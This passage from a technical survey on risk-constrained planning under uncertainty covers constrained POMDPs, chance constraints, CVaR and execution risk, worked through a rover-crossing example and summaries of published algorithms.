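$$\max_{y\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,n,a} R(s,a)\,y(s,n,a)$$

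subject to

$$\sum_{a} y(s',n',a) = \mathbf{1}\big[(s',n')=(s_0,n_0)\big] + \gamma\sum_{s,n,a} P(s',n' \mid s,n,a)\,y(s,n,a) \quad\text{for every } (s',n'),$$

$$\sum_{s,n,a} c(s,a)\,y(s,n,a)\ \le\ C.$$

The first constraint balances arrivals and departures. The agent can act in a pair only as often as it gets there, either by starting there or by arriving from another pair. The term $P(s',n'\mid s,n,a)$ equals the fraction of counts above if $n'$ is what the count update produces, and zero otherwise. The second constraint limits the expected total cost. Once a solver has found the best $y$, the policy takes action $a$ in $(s,n)$ with probability

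$$\pi(a\mid s,n)=\frac{y(s,n,a)}{\sum_{a'}y(s,n,a')}.$$

The difficulty is the number of pairs. Counts help a little because they ignore the order of events. Ten trials with two possible outcomes each can produce 1,024 sequences but only 11 sets of counts. But with no limit on the number of steps, there are infinitely many pairs, so Lee and colleagues keep a finite sample of beliefs. After each exact update, their agent jumps at random to a nearby sampled belief, and they prove a bound on the resulting error in the value.

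*Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier method for constrained POMDPs that replaces a belief with a weighted mixture of sampled beliefs. Lee and colleagues could not simply reuse it because they knew of no straightforward way to build an arbitrary Dirichlet distribution from a few others.

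Kim and colleagues solve the problem by dynamic programming instead. Their planner tracks the "admissible cost" $d$, the expected cost the agent can still incur without breaking the limit. After a step with cost $c$, the admissible cost becomes $(d-c)/\gamma$, and a small linear program divides it among the possible next observations. They acknowledge that their algorithm's numerical approximations could still lead it to break the limit.

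### From expected cost to the probability of harm

This program constrains irreversible harm only if the designer chooses a cost that represents it. An undiscounted cost of 1 on entry to the harm set $H$, as introduced earlier, turns the cost limit into a limit on the probability of harm, as Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) prove in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. Their example is a chemical plant that could explode, where measuring the explosion and the plant's output on a single scale seems inappropriate. Designers often do this anyway by attaching a large negative reward to the explosion, but Geibel and Wysotzki object that this leaves the probability of an explosion unknown.

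With a fixed horizon, the linear program can enforce the chance constraint exactly. Every step adds 1 to the counts, so their total shows how many steps have passed, and the same pair $(s,n)$ can never occur twice in a run. Without discounting, $y(s,n,a)$ is then simply the probability that the agent reaches $(s,n)$ and takes action $a$ there. The constraint becomes

$$\sum_{s\notin H,\,n,\,a} y(s,n,a)\sum_{s'\in H} P(s'\mid s,n,a)\ \le\ \Delta.$$

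If the agent updates its counts exactly, any policy that satisfies this constraint has a probability of harm of at most $\Delta$, averaged over the prior.

Lee and colleagues discount costs as well as rewards, which keeps the totals finite when the task has no end. Let $\tau$ be the step on which harm occurs, and suppose that it costs $\gamma^\tau$. For harm that occurs by step $T$, this cost is at least $\gamma^T$, so

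$$\gamma^T\,\Pr(\tau\le T)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^\tau\,\mathbf{1}[\tau\le T]\big]\ \le\ c,$$

where $c$ is now the limit on expected discounted cost. The probability of harm by step $T$ is therefore at most $c/\gamma^T$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $c=0.01$, this quickly becomes a weak bound.

| Steps $T$ | $\gamma^T$ | Bound on harm by step $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.027 |
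| 200 | 0.134 | 0.075 |
| 300 | 0.049 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.018 | 0.56 |
| 460 | 0.0098 | none (above 1) |

An agent can actually reach these figures. If it behaves safely for 399 steps and then takes an action with a 56 percent chance of destroying it, its expected discounted cost is 0.01. The designer can restore the intended limit by setting $c=\Delta\gamma^T$, but for 400 steps this means $c\approx 0.00018$. A risk in the first few steps would then have to be more than fifty times smaller than the designer intended, and an agent often takes early risks in order to learn.

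A better solution is to discount only the rewards. Kim and colleagues note that the model permits different discount factors for rewards and costs, although their program used the same one for both. For cases where learning without a discount is unstable, Geibel and Wysotzki suggest learning with the discounted risk but using the undiscounted risk to decide whether a policy is within the limit. The discounted risk is never larger than the true risk, so checking the limit with it could only err by accepting policies that are too risky.

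### The rover with one probe

The rover's problem is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a successful crossing is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0. Probing carries no penalty, so the rover should always probe first and then only has to decide how often to cross after each reading. The table shows what each reading contributes, calculated before the rover probes, if the rover always crosses after that reading.

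| Reading | Probability | Probability of getting stranded | Probability of crossing safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Firm" | 0.82 | 0.00281 | 0.81719 |
| "Loose" | 0.18 | 0.01809 | 0.16191 |

The 0.00281 is the sum of 0.81 × 0.001, for firm soil that the probe reads correctly, and 0.01 × 0.2, for loose soil that it misreads. This is the total probability of harm from crossing only after a "firm" reading, and it is well below the limit of 0.01. Crossing after either reading raises the probability back to 0.0209.

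Let $x$ and $z$ be the probabilities of crossing after "firm" and after "loose". The linear program is

$$\max\ 0.81719\,x+0.16191\,z\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0.00281\,x+0.01809\,z\le 0.01,\quad 0\le x,z\le 1.$$

Crossing after "firm" gives far more reward for the same amount of harm, so $x=1$. This leaves an allowance of 0.00719, and the solver spends all of it:

$$z=\frac{0.00719}{0.01809}\approx 0.40.$$

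The optimal rover crosses about 40 percent of the time when the probe reads "loose". Its chance of crossing safely rises from 0.817 to 0.882, and its probability of harm rises to exactly 0.01.

No plan within the limit does as well without a coin toss. Suppose the designer replaced the constraint with a penalty for getting stranded. With a penalty between about 9 and 290, the rover would cross only after "firm", with a harm probability of 0.0028. With a smaller penalty it would always cross, with a harm probability of 0.0209. Only at the tipping point, $0.16191/0.01809\approx 8.95$, is it indifferent between the two plans and able to mix them to get a harm probability of exactly 0.01. Geibel and Wysotzki cite a theorem that, when rewards and costs have the same discount factor, a single constraint requires a random choice in at most one state, and then only between two actions. For the rover,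 that state follows a "loose" reading. They restrict their own algorithm to policies without random choices, partly to keep the agent predictable. Under that restriction, the rover would have to settle for crossing only after "firm", with a harm probability of 0.0028.

### Why the coin toss is troubling

Someone who operates many rovers might see nothing wrong with the optimal plan. Of a thousand rovers on slopes that match the prior, about 820 read "firm" and cross, and about 3 of them get stuck. Of the 180 that read "loose", about 72 cross, and about 7 of those get stuck. The fleet loses 10 rovers, the number the operator allowed, and the coin toss adds about 64 successful crossings.

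It looks worse for a single rover that has just read "loose". Its belief now gives a 10 percent chance of getting stranded if it crosses, ten times the limit. It could safely stay where it is, yet it crosses in two cases out of five, because the limit applied only to the probability of harm before the probe, and some of the allowed risk was still unused.

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". In their example, a rover must choose between two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward but is rocky with probability one half, and rocks do 10 units of damage. The limit on expected damage is 5. The rover's sensor is right 80 percent of the time, so when it indicates rocks, the expected damage in tunnel A is 8. The optimal policy enters tunnel A even then, because the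 expected damage is 2 when the sensor indicates no rocks, and the average of 8 and 2 is 5, which meets the limit.

This policy makes no random choices, so banning them would not prevent the problem. The problem arises because the constraint lets a low risk after one observation offset a high risk after another.

It also makes the plan inconsistent over time. If the cave rover replans after the warning with the same limit, it chooses tunnel B. In a simplified version of the example, Ho and colleagues find that a rover that starts on the original plan and then replans earns less than one that heads for tunnel B from the start. The rover on the slope has the same problem. If it replans after a "loose" reading with a fresh limit of 0.01, it can cross with probability $0.01/0.1005$, or about 10 percent, instead of 40 percent. An older method that Kim and colleagues improved on would also have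 given 10 percent, because it divided the allowance among observations in proportion to their probabilities. It would have reserved 0.0082 for "firm", where the rover can use only 0.0028, and left 0.0018 for "loose". Kim and colleagues' linear program moves the unused part to where it earns the most reward. This is better by the stated objective, but it produces the behaviour Ho and colleagues object to.

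Kim and colleagues also suggest that a designer can rule out an action completely by leaving its cost undiscounted and setting the limit below it, but this isn't quite right if the policy may randomize. Under an expected-cost limit of 0.4, the agent can still take an action with a cost of 1 in up to 40 percent of runs.

Ho and colleagues fix this by requiring that, after every history of actions and observations the agent can reach, the expected cost so far plus the expected cost to come stay within the original limit. The history includes the action the agent actually took, so the agent can't make a risky action acceptable by choosing it rarely. For the rover, crossing after "loose" has an expected harm of 0.1005, so it is forbidden, and the rover loses the 64 extra crossings per thousand. They prove that if any policy satisfies these constraints, at least one optimal policy makes no random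 choices.

### An average environment with a penalty

Keeping the counts in the state makes the calculation exact but very large. Moldovan and Abbeel avoid this by leaving the belief out of the state and planning in a single environment with the average transition probabilities $\bar p(s'\mid s,a)$. Using these averages alone would overstate the chance of escaping through the gate, so they add a penalty to correct for it.

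Let $V_\theta^\pi(s)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\theta$, and suppose that it always lies between 0 and 1, as a probability of getting home does. Their theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}\big[V_\theta^\pi(s)\big]\ \ge\ \bar V^\pi(s),$$

where $\bar V^\pi$ is the value in the average environment after adding to the average reward of each action the non-positive number

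$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}\Big[\min\big(0,\;P(s'\mid s,a,\theta)-\bar p(s'\mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

The proof is short. Moldovan and Abbeel first show that the average environment would give exactly the right answer with the correction

$$\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}\Big[\big(P(s'\mid s,a,\theta)-\bar p(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,V_\theta^\pi(s')\Big].$$

This can't be used directly because it requires the policy's value in every environment. But each $V_\theta^\pi(s')$ is between 0 and 1, so each product is at least the smaller of 0 and the difference in brackets. Replacing the products with these lower bounds gives $\sigma$. This is equivalent to assuming that reaching a next state guarantees success if that state is less likely than average, and has no value if it is more likely than average.

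Consider a move that works every time in 80 percent of the possible environments and never works in the others. In their grid-world example this is a step up to a square of unknown height. The average probability of success is 0.8. For the outcome "success", the difference is $-0.8$ in 20 percent of environments, which contributes $-0.16$. For the outcome "stay put", it is $-0.2$ in 80 percent of environments, which contributes another $-0.16$. The penalty is therefore

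$$\sigma=-2\times 0.8\times 0.2=-0.32$$

for each attempt. If the agent keeps trying, the average environment without a penalty gives it a 100 percent chance of getting through. With the penalty, it needs $1/0.8=1.25$ attempts on average, so the estimate is $1-1.25\times 0.32=0.6$. The true probability is 0.8. The estimated chance of failure is 0.4 instead of 0.2, which agrees with Moldovan and Abbeel's remark that the correction is about twice as large as it needs to be in this setting.

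The same calculation for a success probability $q$ gives $1-2(1-q)$. At the gate, where $q=0.5$, this estimate is zero, so the method treats an even chance of escape as no chance. When $q$ is close to 1, the estimate is only slightly too low. A planner with a harm limit of 0.01 rejects a return trip like this one if its true risk is above 0.005.

The algorithm has two steps, each of which a linear program can solve quickly:

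1. Find the best way home. In the average environment, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching home, which ends the trip, and the penalty $\sigma$ for every action before that. The result is a return policy and, for every state $s$, a lower bound $v(s)$ on the probability of getting home from there.
2. Find the best way to explore. The planner maximizes the usual reward and exploration bonus, subject to
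$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big((1-\gamma)\,v(s_t)+\gamma\,\sigma(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\ \ge\ \delta.$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ is the chance that someone recalls the agent at each time step. Solutions to the second step of the method are usually randomized policies, as in any constrained MDP. Moldovan and Abbeel found that following these policies sometimes made the agent wander inefficiently, so at each time step their agent takes the safest action to which the policy gives nonzero probability, instead of choosing at random as the rover's optimal plan does.

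After each observation, the agent updates its belief and repeats both steps. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that the method can also limit the chance of leaving a specified safe set, which fits the rover. At the start, the average risk of crossing is 0.0209 and the penalty adds 0.0358, so the planner counts the risk as 0.057 and rules out crossing. After a "firm" reading, the average risk is 0.0034 and the penalty is 0.0048, for a total of 0.0082, so the rover may cross.

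In this scheme, the planner does not compute in advance that a "firm" reading would make the slope acceptable, so the rover probes first only if an exploration bonus makes probing attractive. The theorem also bounds the risk of each plan separately. An agent that takes a 1 percent risk and survives can make a new plan with another 1 percent risk, and the theorem does not limit the total risk over many rounds of planning.

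### Averaging over the worst outcomes

A harm limit treats all harm alike. Designers who also care about how bad an outcome is can use the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to the total reward $G$ that the agent collects in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. They criticize expected-cost constraints because it is unclear which costs will produce the desired caution. This criticism is weaker when the only cost is 1 for irreversible harm, since the limit is then a limit on the probability of that harm.

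CVaR has an equivalent definition that shows what it protects against. Imagine an opponent who may change the probability of every possible run, but may not multiply any of them by more than $1/\alpha$. The CVaR is the lowest average reward that this opponent can bring about. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, a run goes badly either because the environment is a bad one or because the agent is unlucky in it. Rigter and colleagues prove that the opponent can divide the budget between these two causes. The opponent multiplies the prior probability of $\theta$ by $w(\theta)$ and each transition probability in that environment by a factor $\xi_\theta$, subject to

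$$w(\theta)\,\xi_\theta(s_0,a_0,s_1)\cdots\xi_\theta(s_{T-1},a_{T-1},s_T)\ \le\ \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

for every environment and every run.

With $\alpha=0.05$ and a rover that crosses without probing, the opponent has a budget of 20. The opponent can make loose soil four times as likely, from 0.1 to 0.4, and getting stranded on it five times as likely, from 0.2 to 1. The probability of firm soil then falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and the opponent can raise the risk of getting stranded there from 0.001 to 0.03. The total risk becomes $0.4+0.6\times 0.03=0.418$, 20 times the original 0.0209.

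If the opponent could change only the prior, it would at worst make loose soil certain, for a risk of 0.2. If it could change only the chance outcomes within each environment, the risk would be 1 on loose soil and 0.02 on firm soil, or 0.118 on average. Protecting against only one of these sources would miss more than half of the risk in the worst 5 percent of runs. According to Rigter and colleagues, earlier work generally dealt with only one of them.

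The order of the calculation matters too. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the CVaR over the posterior at every step of the value calculation. It first averages over the next state for each possible set of transition probabilities, so bad luck within an environment is averaged out before it takes the CVaR.

For all-or-nothing harm, a limit on CVaR is equivalent to a chance constraint. If the loss is 1 when the rover gets stranded and 0 otherwise, and the probability of harm $p$ is below $\alpha$, the average loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs is $p/\alpha$. Limiting this to $\Delta/\alpha$ is the same as limiting $p$ to $\Delta$. Rigter and colleagues, however, maximize the CVaR of the total reward and set no limit on harm. If getting stranded has a reward of $-10$ and a safe crossing has a reward of 1, the best policy with $\alpha=0.05$ never crosses,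 while the best policy with $\alpha=0.5$ crosses only after "firm". The designer controls the probability of harm only indirectly, through $\alpha$ and the penalty for losing the rover.

To find a policy, Rigter and colleagues turn the definition into a game. The agent picks an action, then the opponent changes the probabilities of the next state. The opponent's remaining budget becomes part of the state. They search the game with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

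Later work has cast doubt on the equation behind this game, which Rigter and colleagues extended from a 2015 method for ordinary MDPs. In one example in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the 2015 method estimates a CVaR of 100 for an action whose true CVaR is 0, and the action it chooses can be worse than the best one by any amount. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) list Rigter and colleagues' paper among those that build on the method, and prove that its step-by-step calculation can overestimate a policy's CVaR but never underestimate it, so its errors make a policy look safer than it is. This problem does not affect CVaR computed over whole runs, as in the rover example, or the rewards in Rigter and colleagues' simulations, which were measured by running the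 policies.

Their search also depends heavily on an exact posterior. The opponent's options depend on the precise probabilities of the next states, so the planner must compute the posterior at every node of the search tree. This excludes complex priors and root sampling, a common shortcut in which the planner draws one environment from the belief at the start of each simulated future and uses it throughout.

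## Proofs for an exact posterior: chance-constrained planning over beliefs

In the planning problems so far, the agent can observe its own state, and only the parameter $\theta$ is hidden. Many machines cannot observe their state exactly. An underwater vehicle near a reef, for instance, has only a rough estimate of its position, and a sonar reading reduces the uncertainty without removing it. Its belief $b(s,\theta)$ therefore covers the state as well as the parameter, and at each step it receives an observation $o$ whose probabilities given the hidden state are known. In a chance-constrained POMDP, the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet the chance constraint.

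### Execution risk

To check a policy against this limit, the planner must compute the policy's probability of harm over a branching tree of future beliefs. *RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) does this with the execution risk, which is the probability that following the policy from a given belief onward leads to harm.

Suppose the agent has come to no harm yet, holds the belief $b$, and takes the action $a$ that its policy $\pi$ prescribes. The immediate risk is

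$$r(b,a)=\sum_{s,\theta} b(s,\theta)\sum_{s'\in H}P(s'\mid s,a,\theta).$$

If the agent survives, it receives an observation and moves to a new belief, from which the policy again has some execution risk. So

$$\mathrm{er}^\pi(b)=r(b,a)+\big(1-r(b,a)\big)\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid b,a,\text{survival})\;\mathrm{er}^\pi\big(b^{a,o}\big).$$

The belief $b^{a,o}$ is conditioned on the action, the observation and the agent's survival. To compute it, the planner applies Bayes' rule, deletes every state in $H$, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The execution risk is zero at the end of the horizon, so the planner can compute it backwards from there. The chance constraint is $\mathrm{er}^\pi(b_0)\le\Delta$.

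Deleting the harmful states prevents double counting. A rover that gets stuck on the first of five steps is in $H$ on all five, so a planner that added up the probability of being in $H$ at each step would count one accident five times.

Deleting the unsafe part of the belief complicates planning if the agent might not notice the harm. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) point out in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* that the chance constraint carries only the safe part forward, so it gives future observations different probabilities from the ones the reward calculation needs. For example, a vehicle with a slow leak may go on taking sonar readings, which belong in the forecast of rewards but not in the risk of future harm. The planner therefore has to keep track of both sets of probabilities.

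### Why survival is evidence

Like the robot on gravel, the rover faces a lower predicted risk after each attempt that it survives. Suppose it has to cross the slope five times without probing. The first crossing has a risk of 0.0209. If the rover gets across, loose soil becomes less likely, because the rover would have survived on loose soil only 80 percent of the time:

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.8}{0.1\times 0.8+0.9\times 0.999}=\frac{0.08}{0.9791}\approx 0.082.$$

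The recursion uses this new belief for the second crossing, and so on.

| Crossing | Probability of loose soil beforehand | Risk of this crossing | Total probability of harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.0209 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.082 | 0.0173 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.0142 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 0.054 | 0.0117 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.044 | 0.0097 | 0.072 |

A planner that treated every crossing as an independent risk of 0.0209 would calculate a total risk over five crossings of $1-0.9791^5\approx 0.100$ instead of 0.072. The gap grows with the number of crossings. For a hundred crossings, the correct figure is 0.19, but the calculation that assumes independence gives 0.88.

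This effect is easy to lose in practice. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) combines the immediate failure probability $p$ with the probability $p'$ of failing later, which a neural network predicts, as $p+(1-p)p'$. This looks like the recursion above, but its derivation assumes that the two failures are independent. The formula holds without that assumption if $p'$ comes from a belief that takes survival into account, but it can be wrong if the belief ignores survival.

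For the rover, the mistake is cautious because it overstates the risk, but it can also understate it. Suppose exactly one of two doors is fatal, with each equally likely to be the fatal one, and a plan goes through both. An agent that survives the first door knows that the second will kill it, so the plan is certain to end in harm. The independent calculation gives a probability of only $0.5+0.5\times 0.5=0.75$.

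### Pruning with bounds on risk

Computing the execution risk of one policy is straightforward, but the number of policies is enormous. RAO\*, an algorithm by Santana and colleagues, builds a tree in which the agent's actions alternate with the observations it might receive, and tries to avoid expanding most of it. It decides where to search next using an optimistic estimate of the reward still available. It also uses an optimistic estimate of the remaining risk, which never exceeds the lowest risk any policy could achieve from a given belief. If even this estimate puts a branch over the limit, every way of continuing would exceed the limit, so the algorithm discards the branch.

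The simplest such estimate is zero, and even that is enough to rule out one of the rover's options. Crossing without probing has an immediate risk of 0.0209, above the limit of 0.01, so the planner can discard it and everything that might follow.

Probing is harmless, so it stays in the tree. Rearranging the recursion then shows how much risk the agent could take after each reading:

$$\mathrm{er}^\pi\big(b^{a,o}\big)\ \le\ \frac{1}{\Pr(o)}\left(\frac{\Delta-r(b,a)}{1-r(b,a)}-\sum_{o'\ne o}\Pr(o')\,\underline{\mathrm{er}}\big(b^{a,o'}\big)\right),$$

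where the probabilities assume survival and $\underline{\mathrm{er}}$ is the optimistic estimate for the other readings. After a "loose" reading, which has probability 0.18, the most the rover could take is $0.01/0.18\approx 0.056$. Crossing then has a risk of 0.1005, so the planner discards that too. What remains is to cross only after "firm", with a total harm of 0.0028. RAO\* considers only deterministic policies, so it never finds the plan that crosses after some of the "loose" readings by tossing a coin.

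Passing the test is necessary for a plan to be safe, but not sufficient. Suppose the limit is 0.01, two readings are equally likely, and after each one the agent can take a useful action with a risk of 0.015. Either action alone adds 0.0075 to the total, so it passes, because the other branch might carry no risk. Together they add 0.015, which exceeds the limit. Zhitnikov and Indelman raise this objection to the pruning in RAO\*. The planner still has to check every action it keeps.

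With many readings, the planner must choose which ones get a share of the limit. This is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of fixed capacity, and it is NP-hard. Researchers disagree about whether RAO\* is optimal. Santana and colleagues describe its policies as optimal among deterministic policies with a finite horizon. According to *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), it does not always return an optimal solution and has no bound on how much reward it misses.

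*Vulcan* (2018) treats RAO\*'s policies as optimal but shows that finding them can be slow. RAO\* is fast even on very large problems when it has good estimates of reward and risk, but these are hard to construct for poorly understood environments, which are where an agent has to explore. In the worst case, RAO\* recomputes the best policy every time the tree grows and goes through every policy. With two actions, two observations and five decisions, the tree has only 341 beliefs at which the agent decides, but there are about two billion deterministic policies. *Vulcan* offers an alternative for agents that can see their own state, which samples possible futures and may have to explore every state but not every policy.

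If the search stops early to save time, it can underestimate a plan's risk. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example in which RAO\* stops before it has explored one of the states that its policy can reach. RAO\* then relies on an optimistic estimate of the risk from that state, which in the simplest case is zero. An underestimate works for discarding plans, because it never rejects a safe one, but approving a plan requires an overestimate. The paper's own algorithm therefore starts by assuming that failure is certain and lowers its estimate of the risk only as it finds enough paths that succeed.

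### At the start or at every belief

The constraint $\mathrm{er}^\pi(b_0)\le\Delta$ limits the risk computed from the initial belief $b_0$. A designer can instead require $\mathrm{er}^\pi(b)\le\Delta$ at every belief $b$ that the agent can reach before any harm occurs. This is at least as strict, because $b_0$ is one of those beliefs.

A limit at every belief still applies after the rover sees a "loose" reading. It cuts crossings after that reading from about 40 percent to at most about 10 percent, the same as for a rover that replans with a fresh limit.

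| Where the limit of 0.01 applies | Crossings after "loose" | Probability of harm | Probability of crossing safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start only | 40% | 0.0100 | 0.882 |
| At every reachable belief | 10% | 0.0046 | 0.833 |
| At every belief, and to each action actually taken | none | 0.0028 | 0.817 |

The last row is Ho and colleagues' rule. According to Zhitnikov and Indelman, RAO\* enforces its constraint from every belief at which the agent still has a decision to make. This changes nothing for the rover, because a deterministic policy can't cross after "loose" in either case. It would matter if warnings were rarer. A reading that occurs one time in twenty and signals a 10 percent risk adds only 0.005 to the total, so a limit applied only at the start would let the agent ignore the warning every time.

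Under the stricter constraint, the rover makes about 5 fewer successful crossings in every hundred, but some of that loss may be imaginary. Like Ho and colleagues, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, object to a limit that applies only at the start because a robot that replans won't act as it predicted. Suppose the rover must choose between probing the slope and taking a safe detour worth 0.85. With the limit only at the start, the planner calculates that probing is worth 0.882 and sends the rover to the slope. If the reading is "loose", the rover replans with the limit of 0.01 and crosses only 10 percent of the time, so probing was really worth 0.833, less than the detour.

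### Limiting the beliefs themselves

Zhitnikov and Indelman object more generally that a chance constraint limits only the average risk across possible future observations. It therefore doesn't distinguish a policy that has a small risk after every observation from one that is almost always safe but occasionally leads to a belief in which disaster is likely. Imposing the limit at every belief only partly solves this, because the risk from each belief is still an average over the observations that come after it.

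Their alternative constrains the beliefs directly. Along any sequence of future observations, the agent passes through a sequence of beliefs, and the designer calls the sequence safe if none of those beliefs gives harm a probability above $\Delta$. The policy must then produce a safe sequence with probability at least $1-\eta$:

$$\Pr\big(b_i(H)\le\Delta\ \text{ for every step } i\ \big|\ b_0,\pi\big)\ \ge\ 1-\eta.$$

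The constraint now has two parameters, $\Delta$ and $\eta$. The designer tolerates danger up to $\Delta$ in a single belief, and $\eta$ is the share of possible futures in which the agent may exceed $\Delta$.

The rover example shows why the timing of the belief check matters. After trying to cross, the rover can see whether it is stuck, so it assigns harm a probability of either 0 or 1. In their later paper, Zhitnikov and Indelman also constrain the belief that the agent holds after choosing an action but before seeing the result. If the rover chooses to cross, the probability of harm under this belief is 0.0034 after a "firm" reading, which is acceptable, and 0.1005 after a "loose" one, which is not. If the rover always crosses after "loose", this probability exceeds $\Delta$ in 18 percent of futures. The constraint forbids this with $\eta=0.05$ but allows it with $\eta=0.2$, in which case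 the total probability of harm goes back up to 0.0209, twice the limit.

So the belief constraint is stricter than a chance constraint only if $\eta$ is small. For irreversible harm, one can work out what it implies for the total. The agent never leaves $H$, so harm has occurred within the horizon exactly when the final state is in $H$. The average over all futures of an exact final belief is the actual probability of harm. At most a fraction $\eta$ of those final beliefs can exceed $\Delta$, and none can exceed 1, so

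$$\Pr(\text{harm})\ \le\ \eta+(1-\eta)\Delta.$$

With $\Delta=0.01$ and $\eta=0.05$, this is about 0.06. With $\eta=0$, it is $\Delta$, consistent with Zhitnikov and Indelman's analysis that their strictest case is very close to a chance constraint.

The formulation also makes pruning simpler. Their test is both necessary and sufficient, so the planner doesn't have to recheck the actions it keeps. In the later paper they build the test into Monte Carlo tree search, remove every action that breaks the constraint, and correct the estimates those actions had influenced. The correction matters because tree search usually values a belief by averaging over the actions it has tried there. If a planner tries crossing and staying put equally often after a "loose" reading, it values that belief at about 0.45. If crossing is forbidden, the true value is zero, and the planner has been overrating the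 probe that led there.

They contrast this with earlier tree-search methods that satisfy an average constraint only after the search has converged, which in principle takes infinite time. Their search can stop at any time and return an action that is safe with respect to the tree built so far, though before convergence this guarantee does not cover futures the search has not yet sampled. They also prove that a version of the algorithm converges, with a probability of error that falls exponentially.

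### From a safety margin to a chance constraint

Robots often come close to an accident without having one, and a yes-or-no definition of harm ignores how close. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, use a margin instead. Their robot can measure its state but not a fixed parameter $\theta$, such as the exact position of a slot into which it has to push a box. The margin is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't, and might be the clearance in millimetres. Let $M$ be the smallest margin over the planning horizon. The robot must choose commands for which

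$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(-M)\ \le\ 0,$$

so that in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, the average margin is still not negative. Enwerem and colleagues state this in terms of a safety level $\beta=1-\alpha$.

Their central theorem is that this implies a chance constraint, $\Pr(M<0)\le\alpha$. When $\alpha=0.05$, every outcome in the worst 5 percent has a margin no larger than the margin at the border with the rest. If the margins in the worst 5 percent average zero or more, the margin at the border must be at least zero, and so must the margins of the other 95 percent.

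A plan can satisfy a chance constraint and still violate the CVaR constraint. Suppose a plan keeps a clearance of 5 mm in 99 percent of outcomes and cuts 100 mm into an obstacle in the remaining 1 percent. It meets a chance constraint that allows collisions in 5 percent of outcomes. But in the worst 5 percent of outcomes, one fifth have a clearance of $-100$ mm and the rest have $+5$ mm. Their average is $-16$ mm, so the plan violates the CVaR constraint.

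This makes the effective limit on harm depend on the scale of the margin. If a safe run always has a margin of $m$ and a harmful run a margin of $-d$, the constraint works out as

$$\Pr(\text{harm})\ \le\ \frac{\alpha\,m}{m+d}.$$

With $m=5$, $d=45$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the real limit is 0.005, ten times stricter than the theorem guarantees. If a safe run scores zero, the constraint allows no harm. A designer who uses the constraint for irreversible harm therefore needs a margin that gives some credit for staying well clear of the danger, and the choice of that credit sets the real limit.

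Their objective adds a penalty for the worst-case cost to the average cost. Another of their theorems shows that as the weight on this penalty shrinks to zero, the solutions approach a plan that minimises average cost alone. The safety constraint still applies, so a designer can stop penalising poor worst-case performance without loosening the limit on harm.

These results hold for the exact problem. In their simulated box-stowing task, Enwerem and colleagues use a controller that approximates this problem with samples, and they say it does not guarantee the constraint. The planner chooses a fixed sequence of commands over the horizon rather than a policy that responds to observations. The robot learns about $\theta$ only by applying the first command, updating its belief and planning again, so the planning does not favor commands that would reveal more about $\theta$.

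*Constrained Iterative LQG for Real-Time Chance-Constrained Gaussian Belief Space Planning* (Chen, Shimizu and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the model of the future further so that a self-driving car can plan in real time. Its planner assumes that every future measurement will equal its expected value. For the rover, this would mean ignoring the possibility of a surprising "loose" reading. The planner also applies the chance constraint separately at each time step, so fifty steps with a limit of 1 percent each could add up to a 50 percent chance of an accident.

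### What happens when the agent replans

The same addition affects any agent that makes a new plan after each step and gives it a fresh limit. Enwerem and colleagues bound the total. If the robot plans $n$ times and satisfies the constraint every time,

$$\Pr(\text{all } n \text{ planned horizons are safe})\ \ge\ 1-n(1-\beta).$$

The proof uses a union bound, which means that the probability of at least one of several things going wrong is at most the sum of their probabilities. The proof requires an exact posterior because each plan's risk comes from a different belief, and the risks can be added as probabilities in a single calculation only if those beliefs are correct on average.

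At a safety level of 0.95, each plan may have up to a 5 percent chance of violating the safety constraint. After 19 plans, the lower bound on the probability that no violation has occurred is 5 percent, and from the 20th plan on it is zero. At a safety level of 0.90, the bound stays above zero for only 9 plans. The simulated robot has a control step of 50 milliseconds, so at 0.95 the bound reaches zero after one second of motion.

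The robot is probably much safer than this. As Enwerem and colleagues point out, successive horizons overlap, so the union bound counts many of the same dangers repeatedly. Surviving a manoeuvre is also evidence that it is safe, so a robot that keeps repeating it faces less risk each time. But risk can accumulate in practice as well as in the proof. A robot that took a new 5 percent risk with each plan would survive 20 plans with a probability of $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent.

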